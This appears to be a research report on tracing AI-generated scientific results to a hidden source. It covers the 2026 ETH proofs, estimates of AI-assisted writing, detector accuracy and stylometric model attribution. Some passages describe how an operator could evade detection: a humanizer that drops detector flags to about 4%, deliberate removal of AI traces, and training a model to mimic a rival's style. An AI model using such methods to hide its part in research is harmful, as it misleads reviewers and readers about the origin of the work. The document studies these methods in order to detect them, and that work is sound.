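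Ryan Williams of MIT is organising the examination of OpenAI's proof with Impagliazzo and Paturi. He described some parts of the proof as arguably routine and two or three as alien-looking, according to *ШІ лабораторії Frontier стверджують, що їхні моделі спростували гіпотезу експоненціального часу* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting. A comparison of the two companies' proofs should begin with the alien-looking parts, because two models could easily produce the same routine steps.

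Editing has already made the comparison harder. Impagliazzo said OpenAI's first version was completely unreadable, according to 许, and the reviewers prepared a clearer one before the release. Anthropic's researchers had also reworked their paper. As with the 3SUM proof, rewriting removes a model's quirks, and replacing them with standard terms can make two unrelated proofs look alike. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", but the raw data for tracing a proof's origin would be each model's first complete output. The reviewers plan to produce a fully readable proof and to hold an online meeting by the end of 2026 and one in person in 2027. That work will make the result easier to understand but move the text further from what the model wrote.

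### Why separate groups find the same thing

Scientists made the same discoveries at the same time long before AI. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton described a study he did with Elinor Barber of 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. Many cases go unnoticed because researchers who learn that someone has beaten them often drop the work without publishing it.

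Derek de Solla Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, showed that chance alone could produce figures like these. Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, two people will reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, which is close to what Merton and Barber counted. Nobody in the example copies anyone. The chance that exactly k people choose a given apple is about

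λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average number of people per apple. When λ is 1, about 42% of the apples that anyone reaches for attract more than one person. With 2,000 people, λ is 2 and the share rises to 69%. More searching therefore means more duplication, and AI companies can add a great deal of searching by running more copies of a model.

The fit between Price's numbers and Merton's is only suggestive. Merton and Barber set out to collect duplicates, so they had no count of single discoveries to test the model against, and Price was free to choose the number of apples and people. Real researchers also crowd around famous problems instead of choosing at random, which makes duplicates even more likely.

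Chance can explain why two groups solved the same problem, but not why both did so in October 2026. The problem may have become solvable only recently. The tensor literature that Anthropic cites was growing, and both companies had models strong enough to use it. Самойлова notes that OpenAI's internal model had already solved 372 problems in many areas of mathematics. The 3SUM paper of October 5 may also have encouraged people to work on other famous hypotheses. Anthropic's model found its refutation eleven days after that paper appeared, though there is no public evidence that the paper prompted the attempt.

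Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation appeared about a month after the first two. This fits the explanation above, since it suggests the problem was easier than experts had thought. But anyone working on the problem after the announcement knew which answer to aim for, so a quick follow-up makes the problem look easier than it was beforehand.

Both models had presumably also trained on much of the same published research, so each could have combined the same two lemmas from the same textbook. Сизов recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, suggested that OpenAI had drawn on existing work. If Alpöge meant published research, Anthropic's model could have used it too, which would explain an overlap without any contact between the companies.

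A leak between the companies could have the same effect, even if it didn't include a proof. A laboratory that knew a famous hypothesis was false would know which direction to search in, and could justify using millions of tokens there. Some people outside OpenAI knew of the result before the announcement. The reviewers' open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, begins by saying that OpenAI had told them of the result and planned to release it. The reviewers had signed no confidentiality agreement. There is no public evidence that they or anyone else passed information to Anthropic, and a leak could explain the discovery only if it happened before October 16.

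But that date comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it. A company could make such dates checkable by publishing a cryptographic hash of its proof on the day of discovery. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents. When the company later published the file, anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the file existed on the earlier date. This would establish who had what first, but it could not rule out a leak before that day.

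Competition between the companies is a simpler explanation for why the two announcements came so close together. By its own account, Anthropic had the core algorithm for ten days before OpenAI's announcement and published within hours of it. A company with an unpublished result has to publish quickly when a rival announces the same one, or lose much of the credit. The discoveries could therefore have been much further apart than the announcements.

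An operator trying to hide would also have little reason to publish the same theorem twice, so two papers with the same theorem are, if anything, a sign of two operators. The main exception would be an operator who wanted a result to look independently confirmed.

### How alike different models are

Convergence is more likely still if different companies' models tend to have the same ideas. Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using requests that have many good answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers described time as a river or a weaver. Models from different companies sometimes wrote identical phrases. A single model also repeated itself across many runs, even with settings meant to encourage variety.

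This means that a shared idea is poor evidence of a shared source, even when a person would have considered the idea original. It is consistent with the finding by Desai and colleagues that strong AI models can usually identify which company's model wrote a story, because two models may use the same metaphor and still have different habits of wording.

Models also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. In *Great Models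 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities grew.

All three studies used models far weaker than those that refuted the hypothesis, and none tested long proofs. A proof gives a model many more ways to go wrong than a multiple-choice question does, so two separate models should make the same mistake less often. An investigator would need to know how much less often, but that is unknown.

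The difference matters because the evidence accumulates. The weight of a similarity is the chance of seeing it if the results share a source, divided by the chance of seeing it if they don't. Suppose a common source would always repeat its mistake. If separate models' wrong answers matched a third of the time, as they would if errors were random, each shared mistake would multiply the odds of a common source by 3, and ten unrelated ones by about 59,000. If they matched 60% of the time, each would multiply the odds by only 1.67, and ten by about 165. An investigator who assumed random errors when the true rate was 60% would overstate the evidence from ten shared mistakes by a factor of more than 350.

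### Which similarities would point to one source

Editors of ancient texts faced a similar problem when they tried to work out which surviving manuscripts descended from the same lost copy. Paul Maas explained in *Textual Criticism* that editors use shared errors, because two scribes can have the same correct wording simply by copying the original faithfully. The error must also be one that two scribes were unlikely to make separately, so the same missing passage may be much stronger evidence than the same repeated word.

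For a similar reason, correct steps shared by two proofs are weak evidence of a common source. If every known way to prove a theorem uses a certain lemma, even a brilliant one, two proofs will almost certainly both contain it whether or not they share a source. The match therefore hardly changes the odds of a common source.

Arbitrary choices are more informative. Most proofs in this field contain constants that the author could have set differently, cases that could have come in another order, and intermediate results that the theorem did not need. If 100 values of a constant would work equally well and authors chose among them at random, a match would multiply the odds of a common source by up to 100. But models choose some values more often than others, and if separate models chose the same value half the time, a match would only double the odds. For example, the threshold that Szeider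 calculated for OpenAI's algorithm is 131,071, which is one less than 2^17. Computer scientists and their models choose powers of two very often, so the same threshold in Anthropic's algorithm would be less surprising than a match on an irregular number of similar size.

Unusual notation can also help, if it survives editing and does not come from a paper both models had read. A new name for a new object would be better evidence than an old symbol from a neighbouring field.

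Shared mistakes should be the best evidence, but a Lean check removes them from the proofs where an investigator would look for them. Some could remain in the printed papers. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes a passage of Anthropic's paper saying that the company relied on AI models, with no automatic test, to confirm that the printed version matches the Lean version. A wrong constant in the printed text, a false citation or a misdescribed earlier theorem could therefore have escaped notice. If both companies' papers had the same wrong constant, and no earlier paper contained it, the match would be hard to explain by convergence. A shared false citation would be weaker evidence, since different models may invent the same plausible reference.

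The two companies did leave the same gap. Each proved its theorem for its own mathematical model of a computer, and neither formalised the step from that model to a standard one. Alkan reports that outside researchers completed that step for both proofs between November 2 and 5. Describing an algorithm all the way down to a standard machine in Lean is tedious, and two teams in a hurry could easily have skipped it, so the gap need not be a shared mistake.

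Because the operators of these two models are known, their papers could serve as a control. An investigator could count the matching constants, optional lemmas and invented names in the two Lean proofs. The count would show roughly how many coincidences to expect when separate companies work on the same theorem, and the investigator could check whether a suspicious pair of papers had more. One pair is a small sample, and its count would be too low a baseline for groups that use the same public model. For those groups, the investigator could give one model the same problem in many separate sessions and count the coincidences among its proofs.

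## Counting AI-assisted papers in PubMed Central

A trace of AI in a paper is a useful clue to a hidden source only if such traces are rare in ordinary papers. In *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated that about 89% of biomedical papers contained them by December 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) The estimate covers help with writing and editing, not with the research itself. It comes from word counts across more than a million papers and doesn't identify which ones AI helped with.

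### From word counts to a share of papers

PubMed Central is the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers. Holzwarth and colleagues took the 1,194,287 papers in English from 2017 to 2025 that had the usual introduction, methods, results and discussion, and searched them for 379 marker words. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues had identified these words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025) because their use rose sharply in 2024. The markers reflect style rather than subject matter, and include both notorious words like "delves" and ordinary ones like "these" and "potential".

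The method needs to know how many papers would contain a word if nobody used AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a straight line to each word's use from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to 2025. Call the line's value p, the expected share of human-written papers that contain the word, and let q be the share of all papers that actually contain it. If AI helped to write a share β of the papers, and a share a of those papers contain the word, then

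q = (1 − β)p + βa, which gives β = (q − p) / (a − p).

Nobody can observe a, because nobody knows which papers AI helped to write. But a is a share, so it cannot exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible and the answer as small as possible:

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the old trend predicted 33%. The bound is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 0.25, so AI helped with at least a quarter of the abstracts. Suppose AI edited 25 of 100 abstracts and put "these" in every one. At the old rate, about 25 of the other 75 would also contain the word, which makes 50. If only some of the edited abstracts contained "these", AI must have edited more than 25 to reach the same total.

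Counting papers that contain a single marker word underestimates AI editing because no one word appears in every edited paper. Counting papers that contain at least one of a set of such words gives a higher estimate. Suppose AI edits half of all papers, and each marker word appears in 20% of the edited papers and 1% of the rest. One word gives a lower bound of about 10%. Ten words that occur independently give 44%, and thirty give almost 50%, because nearly every edited paper then contains at least one of them.

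A set can also be too large. If almost every human-written paper contains one of the words, 1 − p is close to zero, and a small error in p causes a large error in the result. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried sets of different sizes, each containing the markers rarer than some cut-off. They discarded any set with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and, from the rest, kept the one with the highest bound. Nearly all papers usually contained a word from that set, so they assumed that a was close to 1 and treated the bound as an estimate of β.

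The procedure always estimated the share of AI help in simulated papers to within two percentage points. But the simulation kept human vocabulary fixed, so it could not show whether extrapolating linearly from 2022 to 2025 is safe.

### Which parts of papers, and which countries

Applied to full papers, the method puts the share that are AI-assisted at 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. A paper counts even if AI reworded only one paragraph. When Holzwarth and colleagues tested one random 255-word passage from each paper instead, the December figure was 40%. Some of the drop is because a short passage is less likely to contain a marker, but many authors had probably used AI on only part of the text.

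Using passages of equal length also makes it fair to compare sections, since a longer section has more chances to contain a marker. In December 2025 the share was 68% for passages from the Discussion and 32% for those from the Methods. Authors seem to want more help presenting an argument than describing a procedure, although AI may also add fewer stylistic words to a list of laboratory steps.

The differences between countries are larger. The estimate for 2025 was 85% in South Korea, 82% in China and 80% in Taiwan, compared with 39% in the United States and 28% in the United Kingdom. The combined figure was 37% for countries where most people speak English as a first language and 72% for the rest of the world. Before 2023, authors in the rest of the world used the marker words less often than authors in the English-speaking countries, but by 2025 the two groups used them almost equally often.

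The low estimates are less certain than the high ones. British authors already used the markers so often that 1 − p is small. With the published figures, an error of one percentage point in p would change the estimate by about ten points for the United Kingdom and about one point for China.

This pattern could mislead someone looking for a hidden source. A shortlist of papers with AI-like prose would contain many from South Korea and China and few from Britain. This is probably because more South Korean and Chinese authors want help with English, which is unrelated to where their ideas came from.

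### Why other counts are lower

Kyle Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, examined 7.3 million articles from four publishers and estimated that 57% contained AI-associated language in 2025. The comparable figure is the 77% for the whole year, not the 89% for December. Siler's method compares the number of marker words per 1,000 words in articles from before and after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that it implicitly assumes the rates in human and AI-assisted writing don't overlap. They do overlap, so the method misses AI-edited articles whose rate is normal for a human author. The 57% is therefore probably too low, but the samples also differ. Siler covered many disciplines and found large differences between them and between publishers.

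The estimate depends as much on the formula as on the data. For abstracts from 2024, Kobak and colleagues reported a lower bound of 13.5% using the plain gap, q − p. The new method gives 31% for that year, though on a different collection of papers.

A detector, a program that judges individual texts, gives a much lower figure. *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes an analysis by the university's Richard She. It found that 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025 had at least one passage that Pangram, a commercial detector, classified as AI-written. The two figures measure different things, because a passage can contain a few words from AI without Pangram classifying it as AI-written.

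Surveys are closer to the high estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing. A paper with several authors counts as AI-assisted if even one of them used AI this way.

### How far to trust the estimate

The most obvious weakness is that human vocabulary changes. People who read a lot of AI-written text may pick up its words, and researchers have found signs of this in spoken English. If the share of human-written abstracts containing "these" had risen to 40% by December 2025, instead of the predicted 33%, the bound from that word would fall from 25% to 17%. Holzwarth and colleagues believe that such changes are smaller and slower than the effects of direct AI editing, but their data can't separate the two.

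In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) rebuilt the method for Korean and tested it on years before ChatGPT, when the correct estimate was zero. Under a strict rule for choosing words, nine of the ten trials produced no markers and the tenth gave an estimate of 0.6%. Under a loose rule, the estimates ranged from −1.4% to 7.1%. Extending a trend by up to three years therefore seems fairly safe in ordinary times.

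Lee also found a word for which the method may give the wrong answer. The Korean for "structural" rose from 2% of abstracts in 2019 to 15% in 2026, but none of the five AI models Lee tested used it in more than 6% of their abstracts. Korean researchers may have adopted the word without AI, or the rise may come from an AI tool that Lee did not test.

Other errors make the estimate too low. Authors delete words that have become known as signs of AI, and newer models use different words. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) tracked 80 suspected AI terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. Thirty of the terms became less common in 2025. "Delve" fell from 4.9% of articles to 2.1%, while "underscores" continued to rise, from 15.6% to 22.8%. In Lee's tests, models from 2024 and 2026 tended to use different groups of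 Korean words. The 379 markers date from 2024, so they will miss more AI-assisted papers each year.

Lee's own paper shows how much a list of marker words can miss. According to its declaration, Anthropic's Claude models wrote all of its English text and code. Yet in nearly 25,000 words, the paper uses none of 33 well-known English markers except when it discusses them, though it does use several words from a newer list that Lee built from 2026 abstracts.

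Lee also reports Topaz and Bahl's objection that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many people use AI. Calibrating it would require a large set of papers whose authors' use of AI was known. To see how much this matters, Lee had models produce test abstracts in several ways. In 2026, the share of Korean abstracts with at least one of 47 markers was 33 percentage points above the old trend. If authors had models draft whole abstracts, that excess would mean AI was involved in 77% to 97% of the Korean abstracts. Having models only polish finished abstracts could not explain the excess at any level of use, because polishing removed markers about as often as it added them.

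The 89% could therefore be too high if people have picked up AI's vocabulary, or too low if much of the help is light polishing or comes from newer models. The steep rise since 2023 is much better established because it appears in every count that covers those years.

### From a million papers to one

About a third of human-written abstracts contain "these", so an analyst can estimate AI use across a large collection by subtracting that many, without knowing which ones they are. This is impossible for a single abstract. AI had helped with an estimated 68% of abstracts in December 2025, and the combined figures imply that "these" would appear in about 58% of the assisted abstracts and 33% of the others. Finding the word in an abstract would raise the probability of AI help from 68% to about 79%, and not finding it would lower the probability to 57%.

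Larger sets of words have the same problem. About a quarter of abstracts from before ChatGPT contain at least one of Lee's 47 Korean markers, and Lee advises against using the markers to judge individual papers.

Detectors are meant for individual texts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half appeared in 2013–2015, before modern chatbots, and the rest in 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reworded each abstract and also wrote a new one from the body of the article. Karr and colleagues then ran the results through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. The table gives the share of abstracts each detector flagged as AI.

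| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Reworded by AI, 2023–2025 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Written by AI from the article, 2023–2025 | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer, 2023–2025 | 3.4% | 3.9% |

The flags on recent originals may be correct, because nobody knows which of those authors used AI. The detectors flagged none of the older abstracts, which were certainly human work. But after an AI reworded them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%, although human researchers had done all the science they described. Detectors respond to wording, so an honest author who uses AI to improve their English is much more likely to be flagged than someone who runs a fully AI-written abstract through a humanizer.

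Karr and colleagues' prompt asked the model to improve the prose, not just correct the grammar, though they call the rewording light. They also didn't check whether the humanizer preserved the scientific meaning. Outside authors working for a hidden source would need to check that, which shouldn't be hard for experts.

Free detectors vary far more. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic texts that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service with human editors. On texts from before ChatGPT, the share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% for one detector to 100% for another. Human editing raised the share wrongly flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32%, but lowered the share wrongly flagged by MAGE from 17% to 8%.

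Pangram flagged four fifths of the recent abstracts that Gemini had reworded. If 77% of biomedical papers from 2025 had received similar help, Pangram should have found AI-written passages in far more than 12.4% of them. It may have found fewer because most authors use AI more lightly than Karr and colleagues did. But in Lee's tests light polishing barely changed the number of markers, so it should not have raised the word counts much either. Korean results may not carry over to English, and the tests used different models and prompts. Someone could settle the dispute over how common AI help is by running Pangram and the word count on the same papers, including some whose authors had kept records of how they used AI.

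### Writing assistance and discovery

AI assistance has lost most of its value as a clue as it has become common. If a test could detect AI help with writing perfectly, and every paper from a hidden source tested positive, a positive result in 2023, when 19% of biomedical papers had such help, would have multiplied the odds of a hidden source by about five. At 89%, it multiplies them by 1.12. If 20 of 10,000 papers came from the source, a positive result at that level would raise the probability that a paper was one of them from 0.20% to 0.22%. If only 12.4% of papers had AI help, the probability would still rise to only 1.6%.

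A paper with no trace of AI could be evidence of a hidden AI, since an operator might have removed the traces deliberately. If 89% of papers have traces, a paper without them multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by at most nine. In the United Kingdom, an estimated 72% of papers from 2025 had no trace, so the factor there is at most 1.4. An operator could also avoid this suspicion by leaving the usual traces in.

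Whether an AI helped write a paper is also a poor guide to who did the research, as the 3SUM paper showed. Lee shared the research with Claude. Lee chose the question, typed 1,718 instructions in Korean and rejected several approaches, while Claude harvested the data, ran the analysis and wrote the text. Readers know how the work was divided only because Lee described it in the declaration, since counting words could not have revealed it.

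Vocabulary is least useful for detecting AI use in mathematics, where some of the most striking AI discoveries have occurred. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) studied about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. After 2022, wording changed most in computer science and hardly at all in mathematics, probably because formal notation leaves less prose to change. But in De Bie's sample of mathematics preprints from September 2026, about a third of the papers disclosed that AI had helped with the mathematics itself.

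Bekkerman and colleagues mainly found that little besides vocabulary has changed. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became markedly more frequent after 2022, 199 became less frequent, and 71 rose and then fell. Most other trends continued as before, including those in the variety of words in each paper, the density of technical terms and the way papers are organised. An apparent narrowing of topics in the health and life sciences came largely from standard passages, such as licence notices, that more papers now include. There were a few exceptions, such as author teams in computer science growing faster in Asia.

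These findings suggest that large-scale statistics on scientific writing are a poor way to look for a hidden source. An average over 2.5 million papers would not change noticeably if twenty of them came from one. For the same reason, and because the data end in 2025, before the results of October 2026, the findings do not show that AI made few discoveries.

Studies that compare documents with and without AI help have found more of an effect. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes an analysis of 5,700 confidential grant proposals and 131,000 awards from two US funding agencies. The analysis linked AI use to more generic ideas that often resembled earlier projects. In health informatics, *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that AI-assisted papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers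 but had a similar impact. These differences may arise because researchers with conventional ideas use AI more. But if public models lead their users towards the same subjects, that will add to the false links between unconnected groups.

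## Hunter Alpha: naming the maker of an anonymous model

On March 11, 2026, a free AI model called Hunter Alpha appeared without its maker's name on OpenRouter, a platform where software developers can use many companies' models. For a week, many people thought it was the next model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it came from Xiaomi, which is better known for phones and electric cars. They guessed wrong even though they could ask Hunter Alpha anything they liked. Readers of a paper can't question the AI system behind it, so they have much less evidence for identifying it.

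### The clues that pointed to DeepSeek

Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026), published before Xiaomi's announcement, describes the case that DeepSeek had made Hunter Alpha. The model's profile page listed one trillion parameters (the values a model learns in training) and a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of one million tokens. Both figures matched what Chinese media expected of DeepSeek V4, which they thought might arrive in April. When Reuters questioned the chatbot, it would not name its developer, but it answered that it was a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, the same cutoff that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave.

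Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the model's reasoning style was the strongest clue, because it is hard to disguise and tends to reflect training. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed and concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing systems and showed signs of a different architecture.

On March 18, Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its new model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Pro* page confirms the million-token window and gives a size of just over one trillion parameters. The advertised figures were accurate, but they could have described a model from more than one company. The training cutoff was a weak clue because it matched DeepSeek's existing chatbot, and a new model would often have a later cutoff.

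Dewhurst may have been partly right. The head of Xiaomi's model team, Luo Fuli, is a former DeepSeek researcher who worked on its R1 model, according to a later Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. If Luo's team trained its model in a similar way to DeepSeek's, the two companies' models could reason alike. There is no public evidence that this explains the resemblance. But researchers carry methods from one employer to the next, so a style test could attribute the new employer's model to the old one.

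Ozkul had an easier task than the people trying to name Hunter Alpha's maker, because a clear difference from DeepSeek's models could count against DeepSeek without anyone having to think of the right maker. But Ozkul compared Hunter Alpha with DeepSeek's older models, and DeepSeek could have changed its design for V4.

Similar guessing began on August 20, when another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers first suspected the Chinese company Zhipu, partly because the models' responses were nearly identical and their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, seemed to match. Testers then found that Ox Alpha used an OpenAI tokenizer, and suspected Microsoft instead. The newsletter also describes Hunter Alpha as a test of DeepSeek V4, although Xiaomi had claimed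 the model as its own five months earlier.

Only people who can run a model can see its token counts and response times, and a published proof includes neither. Anonymous test models also tend not to stay anonymous for long, because their developers want feedback and then credit. Zhipu claimed an earlier one, Pony Alpha, after five days. The Hunter Alpha mystery ended because Xiaomi chose to identify itself, which a hidden source of breakthroughs would not plan to do.

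### How a classifier attributes text

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style to infer who or what wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied it to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They gave each chatbot the same prompts, so that the subject of an answer would not reveal its source, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 labelled answers per chatbot and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

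Such a classifier turns a text into a list of numbers and uses them to compute a score for each candidate. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If z₁ to z₅ are the five scores, the probability for candidate k is

e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + e^(z₄) + e^(z₅)).

Training adjusts the scores until the right candidate usually has the highest one.

Much of the fingerprint is in ordinary words. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chatbots. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each answer, a classifier still identified the right chatbot 88.9% of the time. Shuffling the letters reduced that to 39.1%. When they replaced every word with "xxx", leaving only the formatting, the classifier was right 73.1% of the time.

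They also had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the answers. Paraphrasing and translation into Chinese had little effect, but summarising removed much of the fingerprint. For each kind of rewriting, they trained a new classifier on thousands of labelled answers rewritten the same way. An investigator with a suspicious paper wouldn't have such a collection.

Two studies from October 2026 tested harder conditions. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of classifier on news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews from the oldest of four versions in each of five model families. They then tested it on new kinds of text (patents and answers from a question-and-answer site), on text from the three newer versions, and on both changes together. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) compared eight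 models from different families on 799 open-ended prompts, and gradually removed or rewrote the features that might identify each model.

| Models compared | Condition of the texts | Correct | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chatbots | Unaltered | 97.1% | 20% |
| Five chatbots | Words shuffled | 88.9% | 20% |
| Five chatbots | Paraphrased | 91.4% | 20% |
| Five chatbots | Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 20% |
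| Five chatbots | Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 20% |
| Five families | Same kinds of text and versions as in training | 99.6% | 20% |
| Five families | New kinds of text | 95.0% | 20% |
| Five families | Newer versions | 72.0% | 20% |
| Five families | New kinds of text and newer versions | 65.3% | 20% |
| Eight models | Unaltered | 81.4% | 12.5% |
| Eight models | Paraphrased | 71.9% | 12.5% |
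| Eight models | Paraphrased, then stripped of formatting, capitals and punctuation | 55.9% | 12.5% |

Modarres and colleagues used a simpler classifier, more candidates and far fewer examples, so the lower starting figure for their eight models doesn't show that models have become harder to tell apart. The falls within each study are more informative, and the largest fall in the second study came from new versions of the models.

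Ko and colleagues reduced that fall with a different method, ATLAS. It adapts a language model separately to each family's writing, then attributes a text to the family whose adapted model best predicts its words. It also limits each word's influence so that a few unusual words can't decide the result. ATLAS was right 84.3% of the time on newer versions, and 74.3% when the kind of text changed too.

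### From chatbot answers to research papers

All these tests used labelled samples from every candidate or from an older model in its family. Outsiders have no labelled samples from an unreleased model, so the best substitute would be text from the same company's public models. The results for newer versions suggest that this can often identify the company if nobody has edited the unreleased model's output.

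It works much less well for companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Desai and colleagues found that even Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for only 35% of texts from eight other labs. A company's style can also change abruptly. Fable 5.2 recognised Moonshot as the maker of Kimi K2.5 in 93% of cases and of K2.6 in 77%, but it nearly always mistook the next version, K3, for Claude. An investigator who had learned Moonshot's style from its earlier models would have suspected the wrong company.

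The classifier also has to choose from a fixed list of candidates, even when the true source isn't on it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and then gave the classifier Grok's answers, it labelled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT's. The formula above shows how such errors can come with high confidence. Suppose a text scores 6 for ChatGPT and 2 for each of the other four candidates. The probability for ChatGPT is 93%. If a text from an unfamiliar model scores −6 for ChatGPT and −10 for each of the others, it resembles none of them, but the probability is still 93% because only the differences between scores matter.

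An "unknown" option helps only if it covers models absent from the classifier's training data. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested a classifier with this option on analyses of political statements. The classifier scored an F1 of 0.978 on new statements (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But the "unknown" texts came from two models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, and the training data also included texts with that label. The classifier may have learned how those two models write, which would not help it label a third model's text as unknown.

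An operator could deliberately make its model harder to identify. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A company could use the same method to give its internal model a rival's style.

These studies also used AI models, not human experts, to do the rewriting. Experts who rewrite a proof, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did with 3SUM, add traces of their own style. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 who had written 120 recent papers on language processing, and it named at least one co-author for 46% of them. In a smaller test of 34 papers, Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 12% when it had only topic keywords and for 76% when it had the full text, so knowing who works on what does not fully explain the results. A style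 test on a hidden source's rewritten paper might therefore correctly identify its listed authors, which would seem to confirm that the work was theirs.

The evidence on technical prose is mixed. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) gave a program the start of a text and two possible continuations, one by the human author and one by an AI model. When the program chose the continuation closer in style to the opening, it was right every time for podcast transcripts but only 55% of the time for academic articles, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o did better on the academic articles, scoring 73% or 87% depending on which model had written the AI version. Those were older models, and the task was to tell AI from human writing rather than one AI from another. Modarres and colleagues also saw accuracy drop sharply when the task left a model little freedom in what to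 write.

But Ko and colleagues' classifier lost fewer than five points when they applied it to patents and question-and-answer posts, so technical subjects may be a smaller obstacle than new model versions or human editing. However, their samples were passages of 90 to 220 words that models had written from a prompt, and a proof leaves much less choice of wording than a patent description.

### Linking papers without a reference sample

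An investigator with no sample of the hidden model's writing could compare suspicious papers with one another. A clustering program represents texts as points, with similar texts close together, and identifies tight groups. It doesn't need texts labeled by source, so in principle it could find twenty papers from the same unnamed source.

The Grok experiment is somewhat encouraging, because most of Grok's answers received the same wrong label, which suggests that an unfamiliar model's texts resemble one another. But Grok's answers also resembled ChatGPT's, so a clustering program might put both models' texts in one group. Modarres and colleagues distinguished three models from the "teachers" whose output had helped train them, with accuracy of 75%, 78% and nearly 100%. However, they used labelled examples of each model, and doing this without labels is harder.

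A paper's position would normally depend more on its subject than on which model wrote it, so two papers on graph algorithms would look alike whoever wrote them. Modarres and colleagues removed this effect by averaging the numerical representations of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracting that average from each one. What remained was mostly what made each model different, and accuracy rose from 66% to 84% for the same kind of representation. This method requires every candidate model's answer to the same prompt, which nobody has for a published breakthrough.

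An investigator might approximate it by giving several public models the theorem and the main steps of the proof, asking each to write the paper, and subtracting the average of their versions from the real paper. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the method would be useless if the hidden model's wording had not survived.

*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes another approach, which uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of two texts to judge whether they have the same author. It needs no training on labelled authors and works better with larger models. This is a linkage test for human authors. If it were applied to papers from a hidden source, it would probably find different authors, because different people would have rewritten the papers.

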